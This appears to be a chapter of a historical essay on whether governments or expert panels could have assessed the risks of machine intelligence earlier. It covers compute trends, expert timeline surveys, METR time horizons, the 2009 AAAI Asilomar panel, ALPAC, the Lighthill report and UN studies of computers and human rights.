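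A panel in 1990 could have made the same estimates from the same papers, but it could not have chosen the papers the same way, since many of the citations came later. It might also have questioned whether to measure training compute at all. Much of the AI that companies bought in the 1980s consisted of "expert systems", rules that programmers wrote by hand after interviewing specialists. These systems had no training compute, so the series would have left out the part of the field that officials had heard of.

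### What a panel could have drawn from the curve in 1990

If the panel had made the series anyway and found the right doubling time, 21.3 months, it would have correctly told governments to expect training runs about 2,500 times larger by 2010. That is about 11.3 doublings in 20 years. With a doubling time of 29 months the figure would be about 300, and with 17 months it would be about 18,000.

The panel would next have to say what 2,500 times more computing does. For chess it had a rough answer. David Levy and Monty Newborn estimated that a program needs six times the speed to look one level further ahead, and experiments in the 1970s had found that each level added about 200 Elo points, with smaller gains above a rating of 2,000. A program that became 2,500 times faster could therefore look about 4.4 levels further ahead, and would gain fewer than 900 points. According to *The Importance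 of (Exponentially More)* (2022), computing power also has to grow exponentially to produce steady gains in Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. It explains between 49 and 94 percent of the improvement in these four fields and chess.

Each doubling of carbon dioxide also adds the same number of degrees of warming, so a sceptic could not dismiss the AI series for following that pattern alone. But climate scientists could say, at least roughly, what a degree would do to ice, seas and harvests, while nobody in 1990 could say what 900 Elo points, or any other gain in performance, would do to the chance that a machine resists its owners. The panel would have had an accurate graph of growing computer use, which a reader could equally have taken as good news for the computer industry.

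Growth also sped up after about 2010, when, according to Sevilla and colleagues, training compute began doubling roughly every 5.7 months. At that rate it grew about 40 million times over the twelve years to 2022, compared with about 100 times at the earlier rate. A panel that projected the earlier trend forward would have been too low by a factor of several hundred thousand. Atmospheric carbon dioxide has never sped up like that, partly because it accumulates from the whole world's burning of fuel, while a single company can decide to spend a hundred times more on its next training run.

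### Asking experts for a date

Without a measured trend, a panel could have asked experts when they expected human-level AI. Donald Michie, a pioneer of AI research at Edinburgh, published such a survey in 1973. He asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field to choose among 5, 10, 20, 50 and more than 50 years. Hardly anyone chose 5 or 10, and the rest split fairly evenly among the longer options. A panel would have learned that most experts expected to wait at least 20 years but disagreed about how much longer.

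The results of surveys made shortly before 2012 depended heavily on who was asked. At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the workshop that gave AI its name, the organisers asked when computers would simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of those who answered, 41 percent said in more than 50 years and 41 percent said never. Three years later, Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel questioned 21 people at a conference on artificial general intelligence, whose participants were trying to build it. The median answers gave a 10 percent chance of a machine passing the Turing test, in which it must pass for a person in conversation, by 2020, a 50 percent chance by 2040 and a 90 percent chance by 2075. In 2011, the median answers of 35 people at a conference held by Bostrom's institute in Oxford gave 2028, 2050 and 2150 as the dates for the same three chances of human-level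 machine intelligence.

The economist Robin Hanson asked researchers a question that people might answer better, which was how far their own subfield had come towards human ability. His survey appears in AI Impacts' *Guide to pages on AI timeline predictions*. A typical answer was 5 to 10 percent in 20 years, without acceleration. At that rate, human-level AI would be 200 to 400 years away. This is the closest that expert opinion came to a measured trend, and it would have reassured governments.

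Public predictions were no more consistent. Armstrong and Sotala had a database of 257 statements about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, taking the midpoint when someone gave a range. Gaps of 50 years between predictions were common. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for the popular idea that forecasters expect AI just before their own deaths, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. They did find that people often predicted AI would arrive in 16 to 25 years. Their database appears to count Michie's whole survey as one prediction, which gives its 67 cautious answers the same weight as one person's forecast.

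Their best-known finding, that experts and non-experts gave the same dates, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the data had no column for who was an expert. They had apparently used a column recording whether a prediction relied on expert authority, and both of them agreed that this was an error. Kurzweil, Good and Moravec all appeared on both sides of the supposed divide. Armstrong then sorted the forecasters by occupation:

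| Group | Expected AI in 10–25 years | Expected it after more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in artificial general intelligence | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The numbers are small, but they matter for a panel because its choice of whom to invite would have determined the date it forecast. Forecasts still disagree widely after the correction, and Armstrong and Sotala's reason for expecting this still holds. They argued that people become good at forecasting when they quickly learn whether they were right, and no one had ever seen a human-level AI arrive. A follow-up paper, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014), examined five famous cases and concluded that models generally beat expert judgment. That favours a chart like Moravec's over a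 poll of experts, even though it was uncertain how much computing power human-level AI would need.

### What people measure in 2026

The best-known measure in 2026 comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. It times skilled professionals on a large set of software, machine-learning and security tasks, then gives the same tasks to an AI agent, usually six times each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it then fits a curve for the agent's chance of success. The chance p on a task that takes a person time t is, in effect,

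p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ),

where b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the agent's "50 percent time horizon". It measures how hard a task the agent can do and has nothing to do with how long the agent works.

The newsletter Understanding AI puts the horizon of GPT-2, released in 2019, at about two seconds. METR measured a little over two hours for GPT-5 in 2025. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 by March 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November GPT-6 Astra had reached about a 40-hour working week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. The increase from two seconds to 40 hours is about 16 doublings in less than eight years.

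Time horizons have weaknesses that Keeling's measurements never had. Cotra's 12-hour figure had a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because few of the tasks were still too hard for the agents. In the January version of its test, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the treatment of human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, but that a systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller step than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities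 are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these abilities are becoming harder to measure.

There is also a dispute about whether the tasks resemble real work. METR scores them automatically, which suits coding better than deciding what to research next. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the results useful, though within a year the newest models had moved from clearly below the staff's bar to about level with it. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with what OpenAI and Google measured on their own employees' tasks. At 80 percent reliability, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 and 41 times too long. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable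 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. These are serious objections to the exact task lengths, but they cast little doubt on the upward trend, since ten years earlier nobody would have thought of giving a program such work.

Some of the missing record could have been measured at the time. Chess ratings existed, and a patient researcher could have compiled training compute figures from published sources in 1990. The people, clock and tasks that METR's method requires were all available in 1960, but no program could attempt the whole set of tasks. A chess machine, a speech recogniser and an expert system for diagnosing infections each did one thing, so there was no general ability whose growth a panel could plot. Even in 2026, a time horizon of 40 hours doesn't translate into a probability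 of losing control the way a concentration of carbon dioxide translates into degrees of warming.

A panel that began timing machines against people in 1990 would have recorded a value close to zero every year for almost three decades, and governments would probably have found that reassuring. By contrast, after about two years of measurements, Keeling reported that carbon dioxide was rising.

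## How did AI researchers regard human-level AI and its risks?

Without data showing a trend, a panel would have had to rely on its members' judgment. Agencies choose people whom a field already respects, which in AI meant senior professors and the heads of industrial laboratories. By the 1990s few of them talked about human-level AI in public, and Minsky was almost the only one who had written about its dangers.

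### How the subject lost its standing

The founders of the field had not been shy. Herbert Simon, who later won a Nobel Prize in economics, said in 1957 that in "a visible future" machines would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind does. He also forecast that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and it took forty. In 1961 Minsky expected an era that intelligent machines would strongly influence and quite possibly dominate. Nilsson (2010), who had helped to build Shakey, an early mobile robot, collects these statements in his history *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence*. By 1970 Minsky was predicting machines that would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*

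In 1973 engineers at SRI, a research institute in California, surveyed AI experts using the Delphi method, in which participants see the group's median answers and may revise their own until the answers settle. The experts expected a commercial voice-operated typewriter by 1992 and a robot chauffeur for city streets by 2000. In 2009 Nilsson thought the typewriter forecast had been only somewhat too optimistic, but that the robot chauffeur still seemed a long way off.

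Sliding-tile puzzles show why early successes did not lead to bigger ones. A program can solve such a puzzle by searching through arrangements of its tiles. The eight-tile puzzle has 181,440 reachable arrangements, the fifteen-tile puzzle has about 10 trillion, and the twenty-four-tile puzzle has nearly 8 trillion trillion. If checking every arrangement of the smallest puzzle took one second, the middle one would take almost two years and the largest more than a trillion years. Better rules of thumb reduced the number of arrangements a program had to check, and Richard Korf and a colleague published optimal solutions to the largest puzzle in 1996. But many demonstrations that had impressed sponsors used problems as small as the eight-tile puzzle.

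Expert systems, which companies did buy, failed in another way. John McCarthy, who wrote the proposal for the 1956 workshop that founded the field, is said to have told the medical program MYCIN that a male patient had undergone amniocentesis, a test for pregnant women. The program accepted the information.

British funding for AI shrank after James Lighthill judged the field harshly in the *Lighthill Report* (1973). In the United States, sponsors expected far too much of AI in the early 1980s, and Nilsson partly blames the researchers who had promised it. At the 1984 convention of the AAAI, the field's main American society, Drew McDermott of Yale warned of an "AI Winter" and urged his colleagues to discipline themselves and educate the public. In the downturn that followed, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, cut its budget for basic AI and a related computing programme from $47 million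 to $31 million between 1987 and 1989, and AAAI membership fell until the mid-1990s.

In a 1987 article, Jacob Schwartz, the mathematician who directed DARPA's computing office during those cuts, argued that AI had a history of small successes followed by failure to reach the larger goals that had seemed within reach. He also wrote that if anyone did create artificial intelligence, machines far beyond human ability could follow swiftly, and that dictators might use the technology to rule through robot armies. Schwartz accepted much of Good's argument but still presided over the cuts, apparently because he doubted that anyone was close to creating artificial intelligence.

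Computer scientists in other specialties were sometimes scathing about AI. Edsger Dijkstra, one of the most admired of them, wrote in *A somewhat open letter to Nils J. Nilsson* that automatic theorem proving was a respectable branch of AI, and that this was about the best he could say of the field. AI researchers became careful about how they described their work, and many called it machine learning, informatics or knowledge-based systems. Nilsson, who kept proposing general-purpose robots, recalls sponsors asking exactly what the robot was going to do. He complained that worry about respectability had had "a stultifying effect" and had pushed people towards programs that merely assist human thought. Bostrom quotes this passage in *Superintelligence* (2014), and Santilli reproduces it. Bostrom adds that Minsky, McCarthy and Patrick Winston, another founder, felt much the same.

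McCarthy partly blamed the difficulty of the problem. In the lecture *From Where AI Is Now to Human-Level AI*, he said that slow progress had led many people to redefine AI, sometimes in ways that left humans to do the parts of a task that a human-level program should do. He thought this especially harmed students. Later, in *The Logical Road to Human Level AI* (2005), he observed that no program could learn any branch of science from textbooks on the Web, and that most researchers had "consequently" chosen much more limited goals.

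Nilsson made his own protest in a 2005 article, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* He proposed measuring progress by the share of paid human jobs that machines could do acceptably, and he wanted researchers to build systems that people could teach as they teach an apprentice. Some researchers rejected the goal of human-level AI for reasons other than timidity. Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford argued that airplanes fly without imitating birds, that programs already beat people at many things, and that there was no shortage of humans.

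These complaints were all about lost ambition. Nilsson and McCarthy wanted more people to try to build human-level machines, and they said little about what would happen if someone succeeded. Nilsson gives Omohundro's warnings one paragraph near the end of a history of more than 650 pages. He calls the concerns valid but objects that people would have to agree on human values before anyone could build them into a machine, and that disagreements over values often lead to wars. So even if human-level AI had kept its standing as a research subject, more people might have tried to build it without many more worrying about its risks.

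### Meetings of their own

In 2006, researchers who wanted to work directly on human-level machines began holding workshops and conferences under the name "artificial general intelligence", or AGI. The main sponsor was an institute chaired by Ben Goertzel, who also directed research at Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. The word "general" set these researchers apart from the mainstream, which had "largely settled" for programs that do one task, according to *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012).

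AGI enthusiasts also found the subject hard. At a workshop at the University of Tennessee in October 2009, they tried to draw a roadmap to AGI. Adams and colleagues recall that the group had neither a well-defined starting point nor an agreed destination, and eventually borrowed the stages of child development. They saw the lack of a common way to compare results as the greatest obstacle. Armstrong's sorted forecasts suggest that a panel that invited the enthusiasts would have heard earlier dates for human-level AI, but it would still have had no measurement of progress.

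### The AAAI panel of 2008–2009

Before 2010, the AAAI came closer than any other body to scientifically assessing the risks of machine intelligence. In 2008 its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, commissioned a study of AI's long-term future and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell. Horvitz told the New York Times (*Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man*, 2009) that the association would have had to make a statement sooner or later because so many people were anxious about intelligent machines. He thought that technologists were "replacing religion" and that their ideas resembled the Rapture, when some Christians expect God to carry believers up to heaven.

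The AAAI nonetheless included the risk in the panel's terms of reference, which cite Good on the intelligence explosion and Vinge on the singularity. The AAAI asked the panel to review and respond to concerns about losing control of machines, and to address the timing of future successes.

The panel listed 25 members, including both chairs. Most worked in the United States, with a few from Canada, Britain, Japan and Israel. One was Andrew Ng, who had helped to prove the 1999 theorem about bonuses that cannot mislead a learning program, so at least one member knew well how such programs go wrong. The list did not include Minsky, Vinge, Joy, Bostrom, Omohundro, Yudkowsky or the organisers of the AGI meetings.

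After several months of email and telephone calls, nineteen of the panel's members met privately on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. On 15 July they gave a one-hour presentation at a conference in Pasadena, and in August Horvitz and Selman (2009) published an interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*.

The panel had three subgroups, and David McAllester, who headed a computer science institute in Chicago, chaired the one on pace, concerns and control. The interim report records "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. The group proposed telling people and organisations that such radical outcomes were unlikely, and explaining why scientists were comfortable. It also saw value in more research on ways to understand and verify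 everything a complex computer system might do, to minimise unexpected results. Some members wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and technical work on the different forms it might take.

These recommendations fit together awkwardly, because the panel wanted the public to hear that an event was unlikely while some of its members thought nobody had defined the event well enough to estimate its likelihood. People can reasonably doubt a vague claim. A scientist can advise against investing in perpetual-motion machines without defining every version, for example, but that advice rests on a law of physics that anyone can look up. The subgroup suggested sharing the scientists' reasons for comfort with the public, but the interim report gives hardly any beyond the slow pace of progress. It also includes no probabilities and no count of how many members held each view.

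Milind Tambe of the University of Southern California chaired a subgroup that the AAAI's page lists under the "nature and timing" of disruptive advances. The interim report instead describes the subgroup's subject as shorter-term challenges, and it gives no date for any advance. The group asked for research on privacy, on machines that can explain their reasoning and goals, and on smooth transfers of control between machines and people. It also warned that criminals and hostile governments might build malicious software that learns about its victims. The panel knew of no such case, but members thought it wise to fund defences before any evidence appeared.

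The third subgroup, under David Waltz of Columbia University, considered who is liable when an autonomous system makes a serious mistake in medicine or in choosing military targets. It also asked how machines that simulate feelings affect the people who interact with them.

At least one panel member strongly dissented from the "overall skepticism." Lance Fortnow (2009), in *The Singularity*, a post on his computer science blog, reported a conversation with McAllester, who had chaired the panel's discussion of control. McAllester thought that machines might outthink people within a couple of decades and would definitely do so eventually. He expected that people would come to converse easily with computers, which they would notice first in automated help systems that actually helped. Later, a computer would improve itself, and the improved version would do the same again. Fortnow himself believed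 that human self-awareness would always keep the singularity out of reach.

McAllester's first milestone has since been reached, well within his two decades, though this does not show he had better evidence than his colleagues in 2009. An official who read only the interim report would not have known how much the panel's members disagreed.

### Why the parallel with 1975 broke down

Horvitz and Selman, who chaired the AI meeting, chose Asilomar partly because it is a lovely place to think and partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss recombinant DNA, then a new technique of moving genes from one organism into another. The biologists had already halted certain experiments over possible biological hazards, and the 1975 meeting led to guidelines under which the experiments could go ahead. That meeting is the usual example of scientists restraining their own research.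 Horvitz and Selman hoped their own report would be just as crisp and easy to digest.

"However, the symbolism stops there," the chairs wrote. The biologists had a working technique, a fast-moving field and a moratorium to end or extend. By contrast, the chairs called progress in AI relatively graceful, and AI researchers found the pace somewhat disappointing. Some panelists thought the sense of urgency in 2009 came from non-experts stirred up by Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* and a forthcoming film of it.

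In 1975, a biologist could name the experiment that worried her, and a colleague could agree not to do it, but nobody in 2009 could have named an AI experiment to stop. The biologists were also alarmed by their own work, while the AI researchers were responding to other people's alarm. That may explain why the AI researchers' meeting ended with a plan to reassure the public.

The comparison does weaken one argument for waiting. The biologists acted on possible hazards, before anyone could point to an epidemic caused by an altered organism. They needed a working technique and a plausible route to harm, but not a measured trend. By 2009, machine intelligence had a plausible route to harm, at least in outline, but no technique that anyone thought was close to human level.

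Paul Berg, who organised the 1975 meeting, told the New York Times that scientists should engage the public early, before the two sides become entrenched as they had over genetically modified food. This was sensible advice about handling a controversy, but it did not address whether the danger was real.

### How much the panel can prove

The panel shows that a respectable body was willing to examine the subject. A scholarly society wrote a mandate that covered loss of control and named Good and Vinge, and it found two dozen prominent people to serve. The society took the first of the four steps towards raising concern without any government's help. It barely reached the second, because the panel's report described the risk as unlikely, though it allowed for a little research. Nothing suggests that governments funded anything or negotiated as a result.

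The AAAI study is weaker evidence about what an intergovernmental panel would have found. An American society answering to its own members hosted it, and the society's president, who likened ideas such as the singularity to a religious belief, commissioned and led it. No government nominated members or asked to see the results. The panel's two days at Asilomar, even with months of correspondence beforehand, were a small effort next to the IPCC's first report, which took about two years. There was also no final report. It had not appeared when the interim report was written, and seventeen years later the AAAI page still has only the chairs' report, the slides from Pasadena and the newspaper story.

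Horvitz's selection probably did not create the scepticism, though. A random draw of 25 respondents to the 2006 anniversary survey would have included, on average, only four or five who expected computers to simulate all of human intelligence within fifty years. Most fair ways of choosing recognised experts would have produced a sceptical majority.

Under a different host, with a secretariat, a deadline and outside reviewers, the panel might have had to finish its work, publish its reasons and record McAllester's dissent. Readers would then have seen "most think this unlikely, for these reasons, and the chair of the relevant group disagrees" instead of a general reassurance, though that would still have fallen far short of a warning.

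### Stigma or honest doubt?

Researchers may have had these doubts because they looked at the machines they had and reasonably concluded that human-level AI was remote, or because they feared a penalty for raising the subject, however good the argument. If fear was the reason, an intergovernmental body would have had a better chance of raising concern, because an official invitation can make a disreputable subject safe to discuss.

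There was certainly some stigma. Nilsson reports that the idea of a singularity had "provoked much derision", and his complaint about respectability describes people avoiding a goal for fear of how it would look. Eden argues that critics of AI concerns, unusually for a scientific dispute, treated the debate itself as illegitimate, using phrases such as "rapture of the nerds". When Eden's group held a conference track on the subject in July 2009, none of its participants argued that people should ignore the risks of AI. The AAAI panelists presented their scepticism in Pasadena the same month. The two groups met separately, and the members of each broadly agreed among themselves.

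There is also good evidence that the doubts about timing were sincere, because even the people with least to fear from disapproval held them. Nilsson had advocated human-level AI for years, but in *Routes to the Summit* he called it an extremely difficult task, and in his history he said only that it would probably come sometime this century. Rodney Brooks, a leading roboticist at MIT, writes that human-level intelligence attracted most researchers to AI and that their failure to reach it shows how hard the goal is (Brooks 2018). Schwartz also had doubts, and he had little reason to fear for his reputation after writing about robot armies in an encyclopedia. Robin Hanson's survey also suggests the doubts were sincere, since researchers reported slow progress even in their own subfields.

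Most plausibly, researchers' doubts about when human-level AI would arrive were mostly honest, and stigma did its damage by making it seem unnecessary to examine the arguments about risk. An expert who thinks human-level AI is eighty years away can still work out whether Good's reasoning holds, but few did. The panel had no cases of malicious software that learns, yet it recommended research in advance. It also had no cases of loss of control, but there it recommended verification research together with a campaign to tell people not to worry. Some of this difference is fair, because criminals already existed and superintelligent machines did not, but films and futurists very likely contributed to it too.

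Two comparisons could better distinguish the explanations. If researchers were penalized for speaking, what they said anonymously should differ from what they said under their own names, and tenured and retired researchers should have been more willing to discuss the subject than young ones. The complaints from Nilsson, McCarthy and Minsky fit the second pattern, but they also fit a simpler explanation, that men who entered the field in its most optimistic years stayed optimistic.

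Selman later described a shift in his colleagues' opinions after AI results improved. Honest doubters would change their minds as machines got better, but the shift is weaker evidence of honest doubt than it seems. Better machines also make the subject more respectable, so any stigma would have lifted at about the same time.

Tom Mitchell, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, gave a small hint of how the private discussion affected its participants. He told the New York Times that he had gone to Asilomar thinking Joy and Kurzweil were far off in their predictions, and that the meeting made him want to be more outspoken, singling out the amount of personal data that companies and governments collect. If the members had been hiding a fear of losing control of machines, a closed meeting with their peers was the place to admit it. The emails from the months before the meeting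 would be better evidence than later recollections, but no historian has yet published them.

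## What did governments and UN agencies conclude when they did study AI?

The AAAI study had no government backing, but governments and UN agencies had been commissioning studies of AI and computing since the 1960s. Two national reviews assessed whether AI research was worth the money. The UN studied how computers would affect human rights and, later, how AI would affect poorer countries. None of these studies set out to examine the risks of machine intelligence, though at least two were written by people who had encountered the idea of machines surpassing or controlling humans.

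### Was the research worth paying for?

In October 1963 the US Department of Defense, the CIA and the National Science Foundation asked the National Academy of Sciences to set up a committee to advise them on machine translation, which they had supported for about a decade. The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, known as ALPAC, first met in April 1964 under John R. Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. Its members included linguists, a psychologist, an AI researcher and two former machine-translation researchers who had lost faith in the subject.

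The committee reasoned that an agency could fund such work either as an intellectual challenge relevant to its mission or because the work clearly promised savings or better service. It decided that the agencies had mostly funded it for the second reason, and judged the field by that standard.

The National Academy of Sciences' *Language and Machines* (1966) concluded that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text and that "none is in immediate prospect". People who read Russian physics papers in unedited machine translation were 10 percent less accurate and 21 percent slower than people who read human translations, and scored 29 percent lower on comprehension. One system translated the Russian term for guinea pigs as "the maritime piglets". The Air Force's service, in which people corrected the computer's output, cost $36 per 1,000 words, compared with $33 for an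 outside translator. Translators weren't scarce either. One government service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month. The government spent roughly $13 million a year on translation, so machines could not have saved more than that.

Hutchins (1996) writes in *ALPAC* that the committee's report ended substantial American funding for machine translation for about twenty years and made people reluctant to admit an interest in the field. He says the effect can be exaggerated, because some projects had closed before the report and others continued into the 1970s. Nelson (1967), writing in *Science* soon after the report appeared, named a few institutions still at work. Hutchins also doubts the committee's figure of $20 million for ten years of spending, because it included equipment and linguistic research that had little to do with translation. He thinks the true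 sum was nearer $12 million or $13 million.

Readers drew a broader conclusion than the committee had. It had looked only at the American government's need for translations from Russian, and it had quoted Victor Yngve of MIT, who was convinced that fully automatic translation would come one day but thought nobody could say when. Before publication, Harvey Brooks, who chaired the Academy's science policy committee, added a letter because he and his colleagues feared that the report might also end support for the study of language by computer. He passed on Pierce's estimate that such research deserved $2.5 million to $3 million a year. Even so, Hutchins writes, the public and other scientists concluded that machine translation was hopeless.

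Britain's review was broader. In 1972 the Science Research Council, which funded much university research, asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids, for an outsider's view of AI. Lighthill divided the field into three parts: automating industrial tasks, using computers to study the brain, and building general-purpose robots that were supposed to link the two. He thought the first two were worthwhile, though their results had fallen short of hopes, and saw little value in the third. He blamed much of the disappointment on the explosion of possibilities seen in the sliding-tile puzzles. The council published his report in 1973 together with specialists' replies, and British support for AI shrank. It recovered in 1983, when the government started the Alvey programme in response to Japan's plans for more intelligent computers.

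Scientists Lighthill respected had written to him that machine intelligence might exceed human intelligence by 2000, a forecast much like Good's. He cited their letters as a reason to compare new predictions with old ones that had failed, and did not ask what would follow if the new ones were right. That was sensible for someone advising on grants, because if the machines were weak there was nothing more to decide.

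A panel on machine-intelligence risk would have had to report that machines were weak, as these two reviews did. The reviews suggest that governments would have listened, since both were followed by changes in spending within a few years. But readers took "not soon" to mean "hopeless" for machine translation, and they could have misread a cautious report on AI risk as an official assurance that there was no risk.

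### The UN's study of electronics

The UN took up computers as a human rights issue. According to Jensen's *The 1968 United Nations debate on human rights and tech*, Jamaica argued at the UN's first world conference on human rights, in Tehran in 1968, that advances in technology had begun to cause problems that the drafters of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights had not foreseen. That December the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to study the problems that science and technology might create for human rights. The study was to cover privacy; advances in biology and medicine; "uses of electronics which may affect the rights of the person", along with the limits a democratic society should place on them; and the general balance between technical and moral progress.

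The Secretariat studied surveillance first. Jensen writes that its preliminary report of 1970 divided invasions of privacy into physical, psychological and data surveillance. The Netherlands had told the UN that listening devices were becoming cheap and that many people were evidently eager to watch the private lives of others.

For the study of electronics, the Secretary-General wrote to governments in December 1972 to ask what they used computers for and what they thought of the benefits, the "actual and possible threats to human rights", and the safeguards. By the end of November 1973, twenty had sent information, including the Soviet Union, Britain and Canada, but not the United States, where much of the world's AI research took place. The United Nations' *Human Rights and Scientific and Technological Developments* (1974) opens with 320 paragraphs on computerised files about individuals,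 covering errors in the files, access to them, and the decisions officials base on them.

An addendum, published in Spanish as the United Nations' *Derechos humanos y progresos cientificos y tecnologicos* (1974), adds 92 paragraphs on computers that help people make policy and run organisations. Governments and agencies had sent the Secretariat little on this topic, so it relied largely on books and articles. Some were papers from a 1972 conference in Florence held by the Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics, so an organisation of states devoted to computing already existed.

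The Secretariat saw that something changes when a computer goes beyond supplying information and starts to forecast the results of different actions. A person still takes the final decision, but may have little room to choose anything other than what the computer favours, and occasionally none. It collected four main fears from the literature:

1. Computers might influence which solutions people find, because people concentrate on whatever a computer can handle.
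2. Officials might stop feeling responsible for decisions that a computer helped to make.
3. Someone might deliberately rig a program for a bad purpose.
4. Power might pass from voters and legislatures to officials, and from officials to technical experts.

The Secretariat illustrated the first fear with plans for surviving a nuclear attack. The planners had studied what they could put into a computer and neglected how survivors would recover psychologically and rebuild a society. This is close to Wiener's worry about a machine whose purpose only imitates the one people have in mind, but here the planners had narrowed their own purpose to suit the machine. The Secretariat illustrated the third fear with a city that used a simulation to place its fire stations where they would protect the most people. Someone could as easily have told the program to favour expensive property or the residents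 of one race.

One of the 422 paragraphs in the study's first three parts is about AI. In it, the Secretariat described computers that can program themselves and learn from experience, said they were still largely experimental, and thought it might be too early to assess their benefits and problems fully. It added that the problems, including the responsibility of the person who "trains" the computer, were similar to those of other decisions made with computers. In a note, it said that experiments in reproducing human decision-making on a computer were beyond the study's scope.

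In a footnote, the Secretariat also cited a popular guide to computers by A. N. Feldzamen, who set aside the "spectre" of computers somehow controlling people. He thought the danger was that people would be willing to change themselves and their institutions to serve the machine.

The comparison with other computer-aided decisions is the weak point. For those, the Secretariat's main remedy was that a person or organisation must always answer for a decision and nobody may blame the computer. That works if the responsible person can understand the computer's advice and reject it in time. Wiener had argued in *Science* fourteen years earlier that people might not manage this with a machine that learns. The Secretariat noticed parts of the same problem. It wrote that the public might not grasp the consequences of computer-based decisions in time, and that the person deciding might have little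 real choice. But it treated these as ways for experts to gain power over everyone else, and did not consider a machine that the experts could not understand either.

The study ended by recommending that states pass laws on who is liable for errors, that people receive the data and program elements behind a decision along with the decision, in case they want to go to court, and that schools teach the basics of computing. The Secretariat also described a 1970 law in the West German state of Hesse that required a data protection commissioner to watch whether computers were shifting power between the state's institutions, and let him act to prevent it. Hesse's legislators were willing to pay an official to watch for a harm that might never occur.

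In ten paragraphs on jobs, the Secretariat listed unskilled workers being displaced, skills going out of date, nervous strain, boredom and more night shifts. It recommended a 1972 resolution of the International Labour Conference, which asked employers to warn workers early about new machinery and to retrain them without loss of pay.

### From dangers to benefits

The General Assembly's 1968 request was about problems. In the United Nations' *Human Rights and Scientific and Technological Developments* (1970), a short report to the Assembly, the Secretary-General observed that the preliminary study dealt with dangers and suggested that the later study "might also take into account the benefits". This was reasonable, since a fair assessment weighs both.

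Delegates went much further over the next few years. In 1971 the Commission on Human Rights asked for a balanced picture and made the right to work under automation one of its priorities. The Assembly wanted more in 1972 on incomes, health and retraining. In February 1974 the Commission asked governments how science and technology could strengthen peace, promote human rights and raise living standards, but did not ask them again about threats. The United Nations' *Human Rights and Scientific and Technological Developments* (1974), an August note with the same title as the January report, describes this sequence and records that the Secretariat issued the main report on computers only after the Commission had finished debating the subject.

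On 10 November 1975 the General Assembly adopted the Declaration on the Use of Scientific and Technological Progress in the Interests of Peace and for the Benefit of Mankind. The declaration calls on states to share the benefits of technology, help poorer countries build their own capacity, and prevent uses that restrict human rights. It names privacy among other rights but does not mention computers.

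Privacy was the only concern about computers that stayed on the UN's agenda. The United Nations' *Human Rights and Scientific and Technological Developments* (1976), an analysis of governments' views, discusses computers under the right to privacy. A 1983 UN report highlighted the 1974 study's section on personal data, and in 1990 the General Assembly adopted guidelines on computerised personal files. The study's section on computers that make decisions had no similar follow-up. A later resolution asked for studies of both the positive and negative effects of technology, as the STEPS Centre describes in *UN Resolution on the Use of S&T for Human Rights and Freedoms*. A 1990 volume that resulted from it covered how developing societies could take part in decisions about technology, contribute to it and benefit from it.

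The 1970 suggestion was at most part of the reason for this. Jensen's explanation is that human-rights bodies had other urgent business in the 1970s, including torture, the death penalty, dissidents in the Soviet bloc, and poorer countries' demands for a new economic order. Many UN members had little computing of their own, and a declaration about sharing technology mattered more to them than one about restraining it.

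### A system for warning governments

In the early 1980s the UN set up the Advance Technology Alert System (ATAS) to tell governments, particularly in poorer countries, about new technologies early enough for them to prepare. By March 1984 the Secretariat had written an eight-page report, the United Nations' *Progress achieved in the activities related to the Advance Technology Alert System* (1984).

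Each ATAS bulletin covered one theme. The second, at 147 pages, covered automation based on microelectronics and its implications for development. In the fourth, the United Nations printed 23 papers from a workshop on alert systems held in West Berlin from 15 to 20 December 1985. Neither volume lists loss of control as a theme, although the fourth's theme is weak evidence of what its 23 papers contain.

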